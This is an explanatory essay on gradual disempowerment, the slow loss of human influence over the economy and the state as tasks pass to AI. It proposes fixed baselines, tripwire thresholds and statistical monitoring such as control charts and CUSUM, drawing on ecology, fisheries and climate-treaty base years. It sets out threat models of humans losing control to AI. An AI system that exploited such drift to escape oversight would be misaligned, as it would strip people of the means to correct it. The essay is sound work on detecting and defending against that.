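# Fixed baselines and tripwire indicators for gradual loss of human control to AI

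## Why gradual loss of control is hard to see

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small transfers to AI. Most writing about the dangers of advanced AI has concerned faster events, such as people misusing a system for an attack, or a system turning on its makers and seizing power. Gradual disempowerment can happen without any such event, as firms, ministries and households hand over one task after another, usually for sensible reasons, until people have little say over the overall result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the routes by which AI could end or cripple civilisation, treats this as an endpoint separate from extinction. People might remain numerous and well off but have no realistic way to change the objectives that AI systems pursue or the rules that govern them.

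One proposed remedy for gradual loss of human control is to record how much influence people have at a fixed date, measure every later year against that record, and agree in advance which readings will oblige someone to act. The case for doing this rests on the claim that people living through the change would otherwise fail to notice it.

### Institutions that need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask what keeps economies and states serving people tolerably well. People deliberately influence them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, but the researchers think a larger reason is that institutions cannot run without people. A state needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and a government that ruins or enrages them loses its means of governing. Even a dictatorship needs human police, who can refuse an order. The researchers follow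 the historian Charles Tilly in crediting this dependence with much of the growth of responsive government.

The economy works in a similar way. Workers have received about 60% of US national output for over a century, and household spending makes up about 70% of that output. Firms therefore mostly produce what people want, because people spend the money they earn by working. Culture has a cruder check, because beliefs that wrecked the communities holding them tended to disappear with them.

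AI weakens governments' dependence on their citizens. If machines do most of the work, they also generate most of the tax revenue, and they can guard government buildings. The nearest thing to evidence for the effects of this comes from rentier states, whose governments live on oil or similar income. These governments need their citizens' taxes less and can act more independently of them. Kulveit and colleagues offer this as an illustration, and it should be treated only as one, since oil states differ from other countries in many other ways.

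Gradual loss of control can happen without anyone intending it, even if each AI system does exactly what its operator asks. A firm that insists on human oversight falls behind competitors that do not, and states face the same pressure from rival states. Fixing a problem in one area can also cause harm in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every household an income. Households recover their spending power, but the government now relies on AI companies instead of citizens for revenue, while citizens rely on the government for income, which gives it leverage over them.

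Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people keep or increase their wealth while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment is much of the reason gradual loss of control would be hard to see. As people lose influence, output grows, crime falls and public services get faster. Someone who watched only the usual measures of national success would conclude, correctly in many respects, that things were going well.

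### From advice to a vote that changes little

In an invented example, officials at a housing ministry start by asking an AI system to summarise consultation responses and compare options for a rent law. The minister still makes the decision and is better informed. A few years later, the system drafts the law too, because its drafts contain fewer errors and are ready the same afternoon. The ministry stops hiring junior drafters, since training them would take years and the system already does the work. Later, the rules become so complicated that the officials who approve them rely on a second AI system to explain them.

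The opposition then wins an election on a promise to put people back in charge of housing. The new minister finds that no staff could write a different law unaided, the budget assumes the savings, and neighbouring countries already work faster. The minister asks the system for options. The rent law comes out much as it would have without the change of government, even though turnout, the count and the handover of office all went as they should.

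Kulveit and colleagues describe most of these steps, though not as one story. The last step comes from David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, he predicted that politicians would become "passthroughs" for systems like ChatGPT, and that candidates would promise human oversight without a workable way to provide it. He also expects that politicians who use AI will represent people better in the short run, which makes the early steps hard to object to.

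### How decline comes to look normal

Fisheries scientists identified the problem of unnoticed decline long before anyone applied it to AI. In his 1995 essay *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries*, the biologist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured later losses from there. Because each generation started with fewer fish than the last, the loss over a century could be enormous even though each scientist saw only a modest part of it, and recovery targets would fall along with the stocks. Pauly thought that old anecdotes could correct the error. He gave the example of a colleague's grandfather, who in the 1920s was annoyed by bluefin tuna getting tangled in his mackerel nets off Denmark.

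A shifting baseline is the tendency of people to take the conditions they first knew as normal, and so to underestimate long declines. Pauly supported the idea with an argument and some stories. Sarah Papworth and colleagues tested it in *Evidence for Shifting Baseline Syndrome in Conservation* (2009), and first set a stricter standard for evidence. The number of animals must have actually changed, and the changes people report must be consistent with the biological data. Otherwise, a young villager who sees no decline may be correct, and an old one who reports a decline may only be nostalgic.

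Papworth and colleagues distinguished two kinds of forgetting. In generational amnesia, younger people never learn what older people saw, so perceptions differ by age or experience. In personal amnesia, people forget changes within their own lives and believe that past conditions were the same as today's. The researchers studied how residents of Yorkshire, in England, perceived changes in local birds and how hunters in two villages in central Gabon perceived changes in their prey. Across the two cases, they reported evidence of both kinds of amnesia.

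Two sets of local interviews about wildlife are weak evidence for claims about parliaments and ministries, and applying them there is an analogy. But the distinction between generational and personal amnesia matters for AI. Generational amnesia takes decades, so if it were the only kind, plenty of people would still remember the start of a ten-year transition. Personal amnesia needs no turnover, and it makes asking whoever has been around longest less reliable. An official who has worked beside an AI adviser for eight years may sincerely misremember how the office ran before it, and a written record from that time would reveal the mistake.

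People can also accept decline while remembering the old standard. Normalization of deviance happens when people come to accept breaches of a standard because nothing bad has followed so far. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea from her study of the decisions that preceded the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Suppose the housing ministry requires two officials to read every AI draft in full. One busy week only one of them does, and the law turns out fine. Staff now have a precedent, and after a year of such weeks they regard the rule as a formality. They take each uneventful breach as evidence that the rule was too strict, but it may only mean that no draft has yet needed the second reader.

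A record of past conditions helps when staff have forgotten the standard, but it does little when they know the standard and have stopped believing in it. In that case, it is more useful to have committed in advance to what will happen when practice departs from the standard.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military AI could shrink in subtle steps that nobody detects until people have already ceded authority. It suggests inferring the loss early with methods similar to longitudinal studies, which follow the same subjects over years. It also says that gradual loss of control still lacks a formal definition, even for military systems alone.

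### Doubts about the premise

Several critics think the process would not run as described. The most direct criticism is the sociological one that people fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the negative feedback that has accompanied earlier technologies, and so depict a society sliding towards catastrophe with no real opposition. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811–1812, the attacks on threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers' bargaining over AI in 2023. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to diverge, which would make a uniform worldwide loss of influence unlikely.

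Kulveit and colleagues argue that uprisings have worked partly because soldiers and police could refuse to put them down, whereas automated forces would not refuse, and AI surveillance might let a government break up unrest before it grew. Jedlička rightly treats this as an assumption. But his own examples are not reassuring either, since he grants that the direct effect of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. The machine-breakers also had an obvious grievance because machines had taken their living. The housing ministry gives nobody a similar grievance, at least not on a date anyone could name.

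Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest erupted, seemingly from nowhere. That concession matters more than the disagreement in deciding whether to keep records, because resistance depends on people knowing what they have lost, and during a long quiet period dated measurements may be their main way to find out.

Another objection comes from within AI safety research. It holds that if people had truthful, capable and well-aligned AI assistants, meaning ones that did what their users or developers intended, they would ask where current policy was heading, learn the answer, and change course. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, makes this argument most strongly about the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies. They deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to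 sustain, and none of them wants to lose power. The notes estimate, explicitly as a guess, that scenarios in which everyone loses control despite solved alignment are about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that aligned advisers were the biggest reason for hope, but gave two reasons they might fall short. People can foresee a disaster and still fail to coordinate against it, as he thinks happened before the First World War. A government may also not let citizens have AI that would help them organise against it, so officials get loyal systems and everyone else gets restricted ones. In the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a sympathetic review of the paper, one of the paper's authors said the dispute came down to an empirical question of whether collective action problems get easier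 or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. The author imagined small states in an arms race, each with a superb AI diplomat, and was unsure whether the diplomats would end the race or find cleverer ways to continue it.

Nobody has conclusive evidence on this. The objection also assumes that alignment has been solved, so it is little help to anyone who has to plan before then. Even an honest AI adviser would depend on the records people had kept to judge whether citizens have less influence than they had ten years ago.

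The same rough notes argue that Kulveit and colleagues are really describing power passing to a few people, since somebody will own the machines and receive the income, and governments can tax AI systems if they ever earn wages. Duvenaud replies that the English aristocracy held the land and the political connections on the eve of the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly failed to share in the new wealth. He admits that he has no conclusive account of how owners would lose out. On both views most people's influence falls first, so measurements could distinguish them only late in the process. The views differ on who will respond to a warning, because if a small group is gaining power, its members have every reason to call the readings meaningless.

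The critics have a stronger point about delegation. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects to treating every decision passed to AI as a loss, since an aligned system might choose better than people do and leave them with more effective control over the result. Duvenaud partly agrees, and expects that even a good future would leave most decisions to AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* more usefully argues that people delegate all the time, and that the danger begins when they permanently lose the means to revise what they delegated. The number of tasks AI performs would therefore be a poor measure of disempowerment. It would show a decline in human control during the ministry's harmless first year of summaries, and would not show whether the new minister could still write a different law.

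Much of the work on gradual loss of control can wait, but present conditions need to be recorded now, because a measurement that nobody took in 2026 will be hard to reconstruct in 2032. The argument for waiting is that a slow risk gives people time to understand it and respond as it unfolds, with better AI to help them. This assumes that people will notice the problem as it emerges, which shifting baselines make doubtful. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* also points out that "gradual" may mean only a handful of years.

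### Baseline, indicator, threshold, response

Human influence is hard to measure because, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, "we lack external reference points" for many of the systems involved. A technician can check a thermometer against melting ice, but nothing comparable exists for checking how well a state or an economy serves people. The people who would judge this have preferences shaped partly by their culture, and no one has yet seen a modern economy that could do without human labour. Kulveit and colleagues still propose indicators, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

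A fixed baseline avoids the problem of judging how well an institution serves people, but doesn't solve it. It is used to measure only how much the institution has changed since a given date. Choosing that date doesn't make the conditions at the time a moral standard. Many people had little influence over their governments in 2026, for example, and a baseline from that year would record that fact.

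The remedy has four parts: a baseline, an indicator, a tripwire and a response. Suppose a town council uses AI to recommend decisions on planning applications, and an officer approves each one. In 2026 the council finds that officers read the full file in 80 cases out of 100, and it records this figure as the baseline. The indicator is the same measurement, repeated every year by the same method. The council sets 40 as the limit the figure should never reach, and 60 as the tripwire, an early threshold that obliges someone to act once it is crossed. The response is a public review within three months, with the power to suspend the system.

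Suppose the figure falls by four points a year. Each annual report shows a small dip that a busy office can easily explain, and an officer who joined in 2029 thinks of 68 as ordinary. In 2031 the figure reaches 60 and the council has to hold its review, whether or not anybody is alarmed. The review may find that the AI had become reliable enough for officers to skip the simple files safely, in which case the council can say so publicly and keep the system. Without the agreed response, the council would see the same fall but have no duty to discuss it.

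## Choosing a fixed baseline

The town council took its baseline from its own files in 2026, when officers read 80 of every 100 planning files. By then the council already had its AI system. If officers had read 95 of every 100 before the system arrived, the council recorded a reduced figure as normal, so it probably set its tripwire too low.

A fixed baseline can come from a past date, an undisturbed reference site, a model of what would exist without the pressure, or a normative standard (a judgement about what ought to happen). Ecologists use "pressure" to mean whatever drives the change, such as fishing or pollution, and for the council it is AI.

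To use a past date, the council would need files from, say, 2021, and a scoring method it can repeat every year. Old records can mislead when words change their meaning. Undark's *Looking More Deeply Into the Past to Gauge the Planet’s Future*, a magazine article on historical ecology, gives the example of Sophie Monsarrat, who worked with wildlife records from 500 years of colonial letters and diaries in South Africa and had to know that British colonists wrote "tiger" when they meant a leopard. Similarly, "reviewed" in a council's log could change from meaning that someone read a file to meaning that they clicked a button. A single year may also be unusual; 2021, for example, fell in the middle of a pandemic.

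A reference site would be another council that does not use AI. This needs no old records, but the other council has to resemble the first in size, staff and caseload. As AI spreads, the councils without it will be increasingly unusual, perhaps very small or very poor. AI may affect them too, since residents can use it to write applications and objections.

The council could instead model how many files its officers would read today if it had never bought the system. It would need data on everything else that affects this number, such as staffing and workload. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the system, so mistakes in the model are hard to catch.

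A normative standard needs no historical data. For example, the council might require an officer to read every file that a neighbour has objected to. The weakness is that somebody has to choose the standard, and may choose one that the council already meets.

### Rivers and their undisturbed state

The European Union's *Directive 2000/60/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2000), usually known as the Water Framework Directive, has five status classes for rivers, lakes and coastal waters: high, good, moderate, poor and bad. Each class describes how far the water is from the conditions normal for its type without human disturbance. The plants and animals of a river with good status deviate only slightly from those conditions. In a river with bad status, large portions of the natural community are missing.

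Countries express this distance as an ecological quality ratio. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, gives the definition:

ecological quality ratio = observed value ÷ value expected under reference conditions

The ratio runs from 0 to 1, with high status near 1 and bad status near 0. If undisturbed lowland streams typically hold 30 families of invertebrates, and surveyors find 18 in one stream of that type, its ratio is 0.6. If the "undisturbed" streams had farms draining into them too, and held only 20 families, the same stream would score 0.9, even though it had not changed and the surveyors had counted correctly.

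This is the main risk with reference sites, and it is serious in Europe, where people have farmed, dammed and straightened rivers for centuries. Where no undisturbed stream of the right type survives, countries can use models, historical data or expert judgement instead, and the resulting ratio looks just as exact as one based on an undisturbed stream.

Each country also divides its own scale into the five classes, so 0.6 could mean "good" in one country and "moderate" in another. To prevent this, countries compare their methods in a joint exercise that settles the boundaries on either side of "good". The European Commission has facilitated four phases of this exercise. Comparing human control across countries would probably need similar work, because countries can use the same formula and still classify the same score differently.

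The directive also contains normative standards. For synthetic pollutants, good status requires a concentration below a legal limit, while high status requires one close to zero and at least below what the most advanced techniques in general use can detect. A river could therefore lose its high status as laboratories buy better instruments, even if its water hasn't changed. A standard for human review that depended on the best available monitoring software would have the same flaw.

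Canals and reservoirs have no earlier natural state, so the directive assigns them the quality elements of the natural type they most resemble. Some offices will soon be in a similar position. A benefits agency that opened in 2026 with AI at its centre has no earlier state to use as a baseline, and the most similar conventional agency may be the only comparison available.

### Fish stocks in a changing ocean

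Fisheries scientists compare a stock with its unfished biomass (B0), the weight of fish that would be there if nobody had fished. Managers often tie catch rules to B0. Nobody measured most stocks before fishing began, so scientists estimate B0 with a population model fitted to catch and survey data.

Static B0 is one such estimate, which scientists hold constant from year to year. Dynamic B0 accounts for changing ocean conditions. Scientists use a model to rerun the stock's history without fishing, but with the same good and bad years for young fish, to estimate how many fish there would be today.

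Penney, Bessell-Browne and colleagues (2024) studied static and dynamic baselines for Australian fisheries in *Implementation of dynamic reference points and harvest strategies*. In one of their illustrations, the present stock is 25% of static B0, and dynamic B0 has dropped to 75% of static B0. If static B0 is 100,000 tonnes, the stock now weighs 25,000 tonnes and would weigh 75,000 without fishing, so it is at 33% of the dynamic baseline. In the model, changes in the ocean account for 25,000 of the 75,000 missing tonnes, and fishing accounts for the other 50,000.

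The static comparison gives the whole loss as one figure, so a manager who reads it as the effect of fishing will blame the fleet for losses caused by warm water. It can also lead managers to take too much from a stock whose productivity has fallen and too little from one whose productivity has risen, according to Australia's fisheries research corporation, the FRDC. The Ocean Frontier Institute's *Climate change is transforming our oceans* adds that the original unfished level may no longer be achievable, in which case a recovery plan aims for a stock larger than the sea can support.

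Dynamic B0 can hide a decline in the stock. Suppose conditions worsen until the stock weighs 12,500 tonnes and would weigh 37,500 without fishing. The ratio is still 33%, although half the remaining fish are gone. Fisheries scientists have a good reason for using dynamic B0, but it builds a shifting baseline into the calculation.

Dynamic B0 also depends on getting the cause right. If heavy fishing has removed the old, productive spawners, fewer young fish will appear, and a model may treat this as an effect of the ocean. The baseline then falls because of fishing, which it was supposed to exclude. Scientists have faced a similar choice with jackass morwong, a fish of southern Australian waters. An assessment that assumes a lasting drop in productivity in 1988 uses a lower B0 from that year on, so the same quantity of fish is a larger share of the baseline. *Key Literature Related to Dynamic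 Reference Points*, a review of 15 papers, warns that moving reference points can introduce risks that static ones do not have. Penney and colleagues also tested a compromise in which the target follows the ocean but the lower limit stays fixed.

The town council would have the same problem. Suppose that by 2031 officers read 60 files in 100 instead of 80, and that applications have doubled. Using a model, the council estimates that officers would have read 65 with this workload and no AI system. The share has fallen 20 points from the static baseline, but only 5 of those points are attributed to AI under the dynamic baseline. If applications doubled because developers now use AI to write them, the dynamic baseline leaves out much of the effect that the council wanted to measure. The safest course is to publish both figures and explain the gap. The static figure should trigger the review,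 since the review is the place to argue about causes.

### What the Living Planet Index depends on

The Living Planet Index is the best-known attempt to measure a worldwide decline against one date. It tracks the average change in the size of monitored populations of mammals, birds, fish, reptiles and amphibians. WWF's *Living Planet Report 2026* (2026) gives an average decline of 73% between 1970 and 2022. Newspapers have often misreported such figures as the share of wild animals lost. About half of the populations in the index are stable or growing.

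The Living Planet Index starts in 1970 because that is the earliest year with a good amount of data, according to WWF's *Living Planet Report 2016 Technical Supplement*. The year has no ecological meaning. *Shifting baselines and biodiversity success stories* objects that many vertebrates suffered their critical losses before 1970, so a population that has held steady since then may be the remnant of a much larger one.

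The total also depends heavily on the start year. McRae, Marconi and colleagues, who help produce the index, recalculated it from four different years in *Balancing data treatments with geographic and taxonomic representation*.

| Start year | Average decline by 2020 | Average decline per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 72% | 2.5% |
| 1980 | 66% | 2.7% |
| 1990 | 57% | 2.8% |
| 2000 | 40% | 2.5% |

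Someone who started the index in 2000 would report a loss of 40% instead of 72% for the same process, but the yearly rate would barely differ. For slow changes, it therefore helps to publish the rate next to the total, because the start year affects the rate much less than the total when the decline is fairly steady.

The method of averaging matters about as much. Our World in Data's *Living Planet Index* (2022) illustrates this with two populations of black rhino. Between 1980 and 2017, the population in Tanzania fell from 3,795 to 160, while Botswana's grew from 30 to 50. Three figures correctly describe different aspects of this change. The total number of rhinos fell by 95%. The ordinary average of the two percentage changes is a 15% decline. The index uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the two ratios of final to initial population and takes the square root, giving a 74% decline.

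A geometric mean is very sensitive to a collapse in one place. If nine populations stay the same and a tenth falls by 99%, the ordinary average falls by 10% and the geometric mean by 37%. McRae, Cornford and colleagues (2025), in *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool*, count this sensitivity as a strength, because populations decline before they go extinct. A geometric mean might suit a measure of human control for the same reason. If nine departments kept their human reviewers and the tenth lost nearly all of them, an ordinary average would show only a small change.

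The choice of weights also has a large effect. The index gives more weight to groups and regions with more species, to offset the surplus of data from Europe and North America. McRae, Deinet and Freeman (2017), in *The Diversity-Weighted Living Planet Index*, found a decline of 58% between 1970 and 2012 with these weights and 20% without them.

In *Mathematical biases in the calculation of the Living Planet Index*, Toszogyova, Smyčka and Storch (2024) give the most detailed criticism, arguing that the calculation overstates decline for several separate reasons. One is that random errors do not cancel out in short records. For example, a population might stay at three animals while one pair of surveys counts three and then five, and another pair counts three and then one. The errors are equal, but the index falls from 1 to 0.75, because dividing by three outweighs multiplying by five-thirds.

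Another reason is that each year's index multiplies the previous year's value, so an early fall lowers every later value. Toszogyova and colleagues found that four records of a single viper population, from 1974 to 1977, represented all reptiles and amphibians on land across Europe and northern Asia. The index for that region ended 17% below its starting level with those records and 72% above it without them.

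Zeros also cause trouble, because a geometric mean cannot handle them. When a count is zero, the index's makers add 1% of the population's average size to every value in the series. Toszogyova and colleagues removed the zeros instead, and the global index ended at 52% of its 1970 level rather than 33%. A measure of human control would soon have the same problem. When a department has no human review at all, an analyst will have to choose a number to replace the zero.

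McRae and colleagues reply that they dropped the viper population in 2020, and that sparse data from the 1970s cannot explain the decline, because the yearly rate is about the same from later start years. They add that removing zeros and short records, as the critics propose, would discard about 79% of the land populations from Central and South America, where declines have been steep. But they concede that nobody has a true figure to check the index against. Toszogyova and colleagues do not claim that wildlife is doing well, and think that even a corrected index might be too high or too low.

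Critics have shown that the headline figure is sensitive to which populations are included. Our World in Data reports that in the 2026 edition, leaving out populations with less than ten years of data reduces the decline from 73% to 40%. So far, the evidence that the global index has declined is much stronger than the evidence for how much.

The index's figures for past years can also change between editions, even though its start year is fixed. Deinet, Marconi and colleagues (2024), in *LPR 2024 Technical Supplement*, advise readers not to compare its final value with those in earlier editions, because the database keeps growing and its contents change. The 2024 edition, for example, was the first to exclude non-native species. These changes may all be improvements, but a government that kept only the published percentages could not tell a real change from a revision. Anyone who sets a baseline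 for AI should archive the raw data and the exact method, so that later analysts can apply a new method to the old year.

### Who gains from the base year

Scientists chose 1970 because of the available data. Governments have more at stake when they choose a base year, as the history of climate targets shows. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries promised to limit their greenhouse gas emissions in 2008–2012, in most cases relative to 1990.

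The 1990 baseline favored Russia, which promised only to stay at its 1990 level. Its emissions had already dropped by roughly a third as Soviet industry collapsed, so it could meet the target without doing anything and had spare allowances to sell, which critics called "hot air". Germany benefited from the closure of East German factories, and Britain from a switch from coal to gas that it had made largely for other reasons. Several formerly communist countries negotiated earlier base years, from before their economies shrank. Poland used 1988, and Hungary used the average of 1985 to 1987.

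A clause in the protocol benefited Australia by letting countries count emissions from land clearing in their 1990 baseline if forests and land use had been a net source of emissions that year. Australian land clearing had fallen sharply since 1990, so the clause raised the country's baseline by including emissions that had already stopped.

Several countries later moved to other baseline years. The United States and Canada both pledged to cut emissions to 17% below 2005 levels by 2020. Their emissions had grown since 1990, so the American target was only a few percent below the 1990 level, and the Canadian target was slightly above it. In 2015 Japan promised a 26% cut from 2013, a year when most of its nuclear reactors were idle after the Fukushima accident and it was burning more fossil fuel. Measured from 1990, the cut was about 18%.

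None of these governments had to falsify anything, and a later base year has legitimate advantages, such as better data and a closer fit with the present economy. It is therefore hard to tell whether a government chose a later year for these advantages or because it made the results look better.

The choice of baseline year would also divide companies and ministries that use AI. Suppose one agency automated early, so that officials examined only 30% of its decisions by 2026, while officials at another still examined 90%. With a 2026 baseline, the first agency looks stable if it stays at 30%, while the second triggers a review if it falls to 60%, even though its officials still examine twice the share of decisions. An earlier baseline would reveal the first agency's decline, and its managers would have an incentive to argue that the older records are unreliable. Publishing the level as well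 as the change removes some of the unfairness. It also helps to agree on the year before anyone knows how each party would score.

### Candidate dates for human control of AI

A baseline from before 2022 would avoid most of the influence of modern chatbots, which any official can now ask to draft a letter or summarise a file, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It would still reflect some use of AI, because algorithms already ranked news feeds and scored loan applications.

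Much of what happened in the baseline period is still on record. Statistical agencies hold decades of figures on wages, household spending and tax revenue, which cover several of the dependencies that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Archives hold laws, court judgments, consultation responses and staff lists. If the archives are complete enough, researchers can score these texts with new methods, as historical ecologists do with old diaries.

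A 2024 baseline makes most sense for software because it falls just before the wide use of coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct programs with little help. Programmers keep detailed histories of who changed each line and who approved it, so a 2024 baseline for code review can be reconstructed later. In a planning office or a court, the arrival of coding agents was not an obvious turning point, and 2024 would be a compromise between an early date and good records.

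Setting the baseline today lets people design the measurement instead of relying on whatever data somebody happened to save. But it makes every change up to late 2026 part of the starting point.

The disagreement over dates has a precedent in the Green Status, the International Union for Conservation of Nature's scheme for judging how far a species has recovered. As Undark reports, its designers first proposed a single baseline for all species, either 1500, to mark the start of European expansion, or 1750, to mark the industrial revolution. More data existed for the later date, but people were more likely to have already done much of the damage by then. Other researchers objected that neither date suited every region. The designers then decided to tailor baselines to the human impact on each species, where there was enough data.

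Tailoring the baseline seems right for AI too, because different kinds of work changed at different times. As in the climate negotiations, the danger is that everyone will choose a date that suits them. A rule could limit this by setting the baseline for each kind of work at the last full year before AI tools came into common use, with the same year for every institution that does the work. Where nobody has usable records from that year, the baseline would be the present, with a note that it probably starts too late.

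Some measurements have to be taken before that argument is settled. Unless the software kept a log, there is no record of how long an official in 2021 thought about a file before signing it. Asking the official now is a poor substitute, because people misremember gradual change. It is equally hard to establish later whether the staff of 2026 could have done their work without AI. Somebody has to test them while they are still in their posts, for example by giving a sample of them real cases and no AI system. How many planted errors they catch, and whether citizens believe they can get a decision changed, also have to be measured at the time.

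Records of the AI systems can also be lost, because companies retire old models and organisations delete logs on a schedule. If nobody keeps the prompts and recommendations from 2026, along with the changes people made to those recommendations, an analyst in 2032 will not be able to work out how often officials disagreed with the AI. An office that can take only one step this year should suspend the deletion of those logs, subject to privacy law, and choose an indicator later.

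### The past was no ideal

A fixed baseline can make an unjust period look natural. *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept* (Alleway, Klein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this has happened in conservation. Setting a baseline determines when things start to matter, and can imply that whatever came before did not matter. Colonial governments described land as pristine wilderness, and used that description to justify taking it from the Indigenous people who had looked after it for thousands of years.

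A baseline of human control in 2021 could do something similar. Billions of people then lived under governments they could not remove. Many migrants could not vote where they lived and worked. The baseline would also record the judgement of some careless or prejudiced officials, so replacing one of them with a fair AI system would count as a loss of human control.

The usual reply, which the Green Status designers also make, is that a baseline is only a point to measure from. Lions lived in Greece as recently as 100 AD, and H. Resit Akcakaya, an ecologist who worked on the scheme, says nobody could practically bring them back. Recording their absence still shows how much has changed.

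The reply is logically sound, but baselines tend to become goals once they enter the law. The Water Framework Directive described undisturbed rivers and set a slight deviation from that condition as the general aim for Europe's natural waters. The Kyoto Protocol used a country's 1990 emissions to set how much it could emit. The town council's tripwire also tends to make the baseline a goal, because it treats a fall from the 2026 figure, but not a rise, as a reason for concern. A review can conclude that the fall was an improvement, but the people who want the change must make the case for it.

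The most important way to reduce this bias is to measure shifts of influence from people to AI separately from shifts between people. An index of the 1900 electorate's influence would have recorded votes for women as a decline, because each man's share fell, but an index of human influence relative to machines would not have. Analysts should also break the figures down by group, because a national average from 2021 would hide the people who had almost no say.

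Those people have their own reasons to want a record. A tenant who could phone the housing office in 2021 and argue with a person about an eviction had very little power. If nobody at the office can change the decision by 2031, the tenant will have lost even that power and will need evidence that it existed.

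## How fixed and moving baselines respond to slow decline

An institution that has recorded a baseline must decide whether to keep it or update it. Updating can account for changed circumstances, such as a change in a planning office's workload between 2026 and 2035. But when an indicator declines slowly, an updated baseline follows it down, so the gap between them stays small.

Suppose the town council starts checking its planning files every month instead of every year, drawing 400 at random and counting how many the officers read in full. The true share is 80%, but the sampled share varies by chance, with a standard deviation (roughly the typical distance of a reading from the average) of 2 points. Then the true share begins to fall by a quarter of a point a month, or 3 points a year. The monthly fall is an eighth of the standard deviation, so the difference between this month's figure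 and last month's will be mostly chance.

### The same decline against two baselines

Manufacturers have a similar problem when a machine slowly wears out of adjustment. Since the 1920s they have used control charts, which Walter Shewhart invented at Bell Labs. NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, a page in the US standards agency's handbook, describes a chart with a centre line at the normal average and a limit on either side, customarily three standard deviations away. If readings follow a bell curve, about 27 in 10,000 fall outside the limits by chance, so staff who find one there look for a cause.

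For the council, three standard deviations are 6 points. It still has to choose where to draw the centre line.

One option is a rolling baseline, the average of the previous twelve months. Those readings are 6.5 months old on average, so the current reading should be about 6.5 × 0.25 = 1.6 points below the baseline. Each month the reading and the baseline both drop by a quarter of a point, so the gap stays at about 1.6 points for as long as the decline continues.

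If the centre line instead stays at 80%, the gap grows by a quarter of a point every month and reaches the 6-point alarm threshold in month 24.

| Month | Expected reading | Gap from previous 12 months | Gap from fixed 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 78.5% | 1.2 points | 1.5 points |
| 12 | 77% | 1.6 points | 3 points |
| 24 | 74% | 1.6 points | 6 points (alarm) |
| 60 | 65% | 1.6 points | 15 points |
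| 120 | 50% | 1.6 points | 30 points |

After ten years the officers read half the files in full, and a report to councillors could truthfully describe the latest figure as within the normal range for the past year.

These are expected values, and noise changes them slightly. During the decline, an unlucky sample will fall 6 points below the twelve-month average about once in 56 months, so the council should expect about two alarms in ten years. Each would look like a fluke, because the next reading would probably be back in range. Noise also tends to make the fixed alarm sound earlier, with an even chance that it will have sounded by month 16.

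A longer window helps, but only down to a certain speed of decline. The expected gap is the monthly fall multiplied by (n + 1)/2, where n is the number of months in the window. The council would need a 47-month window for this decline to open a 6-point gap, and a 95-month window for a decline half as fast. Engineers who monitor AI systems for changes in their incoming data also have to choose a window length. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) warns that small windows are good at catching sudden changes but might miss gradual ones.

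The council could also compare whole years, which removes most of the noise. This year's average should be 3 points below last year's, and chance would typically change that difference by only about 0.8 points. So a moving comparison can detect a slow decline if the council pools enough readings. But it would show the same 3-point fall in the tenth year as in the first, so it would never show the total loss.

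### Adding up small shortfalls

A control chart judges each reading separately, so it wastes the information in a long run of slightly low ones. The statistician E. S. Page published a remedy in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, which keeps a running total of the shortfalls:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + (baseline − x_t) − k)

Here x_t is the reading in month t and S_t is the running total. Subtracting the allowance k each month keeps small chance shortfalls from accumulating. The total cannot drop below zero, so a run of good months cannot hide a later decline. An alarm sounds when S_t exceeds a chosen level, h.

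Suppose the council keeps its fixed baseline of 80% and sets the allowance k at 1 point and the alarm threshold h at 10. In the first four months the expected shortfalls are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. None exceeds the allowance, so the total stays at zero. In month 5 the shortfall is 1.25 and the total becomes 0.25. The total then grows faster each month, reaching 0.75 in month 6, 1.5 in month 7 and 9 in month 12. In month 13 it reaches 11.25 and the alarm sounds. Officers are then reading 76.75% of files in full, 3.25 points below the baseline.

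On the same expected values, the single-reading alarm did not sound until month 24. The CUSUM's practical advantage is smaller than those eleven months, because noise often sets off the single-reading alarm early and tends to bring the CUSUM forward too, but it is sometimes still large. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) applied both methods to escalator maintenance records in which both the times between faults and the repair times were getting shorter. By the 16th observation, the CUSUM was high enough to sound even at a setting that allows one false alarm in about 3,000 observations. The Shewhart chart never sounded, even at a setting that allows one in 50, because no single reading was extreme.

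The allowance determines what size of change the CUSUM catches fastest. In his university lecture slides, *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) recommends setting the allowance, k, at half the shift one wants to detect, so the council's allowance of 1 point suits a shift of 2 points. For a shift of that size, no other chart with the same rate of false alarms has a shorter average delay. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) credits George Moustakides with proving this in 1986. The proof applies to a sudden shift that then persists. The CUSUM still does well on a slow slide, but without that guarantee.

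The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives average waiting times for both charts after a sudden shift. Its settings match the council's if each standard deviation is read as one point and each observation as one month.

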